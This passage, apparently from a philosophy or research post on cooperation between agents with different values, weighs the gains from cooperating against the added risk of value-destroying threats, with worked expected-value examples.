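The shared interest in preventing threats is also stronger for some agents than for others. The widget-lover, whom nobody can extort, has less reason to support a ban than the suffering reducer, and might even profit from making threats herself. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a system that reliably prevented harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable. Forethought notes that many legal systems ban blackmail and extortion but still allow some threats that destroy value, and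 suggests that an objective line may be very hard to draw. Agents in separate regions would have to draw the same line without discussing it.

### Gaining from cooperation and losing from threats

Oesterheld's suffering reducer gains when the art lover relieves suffering in a distant region, but caring about distant suffering also exposes her to threats. Suppose cooperation would prevent 400 units of suffering but add 1 percentage point to the chance that someone carries out threats causing 100,000 units. That added risk amounts to 1,000 units of expected suffering, so she would be better off in expectation without cooperation. A total utilitarian might still favour the same deal if it also created 5,000 units of happiness.

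The suffering reducer breaks even at an added risk of 0.4 percentage points. Only the risk that cooperation adds counts against it, because staying out would not protect her from threats that others would make either way.

Cooperation could also reduce the risk of threats. Suppose there is by default a 1 per cent chance that other agents would cause those 100,000 units of suffering. A deal that prevented this would be worth 1,000 units to her, two and a half times the suffering that the first deal relieved. An agreement not to cause suffering might therefore be the most valuable thing other agents could offer her.
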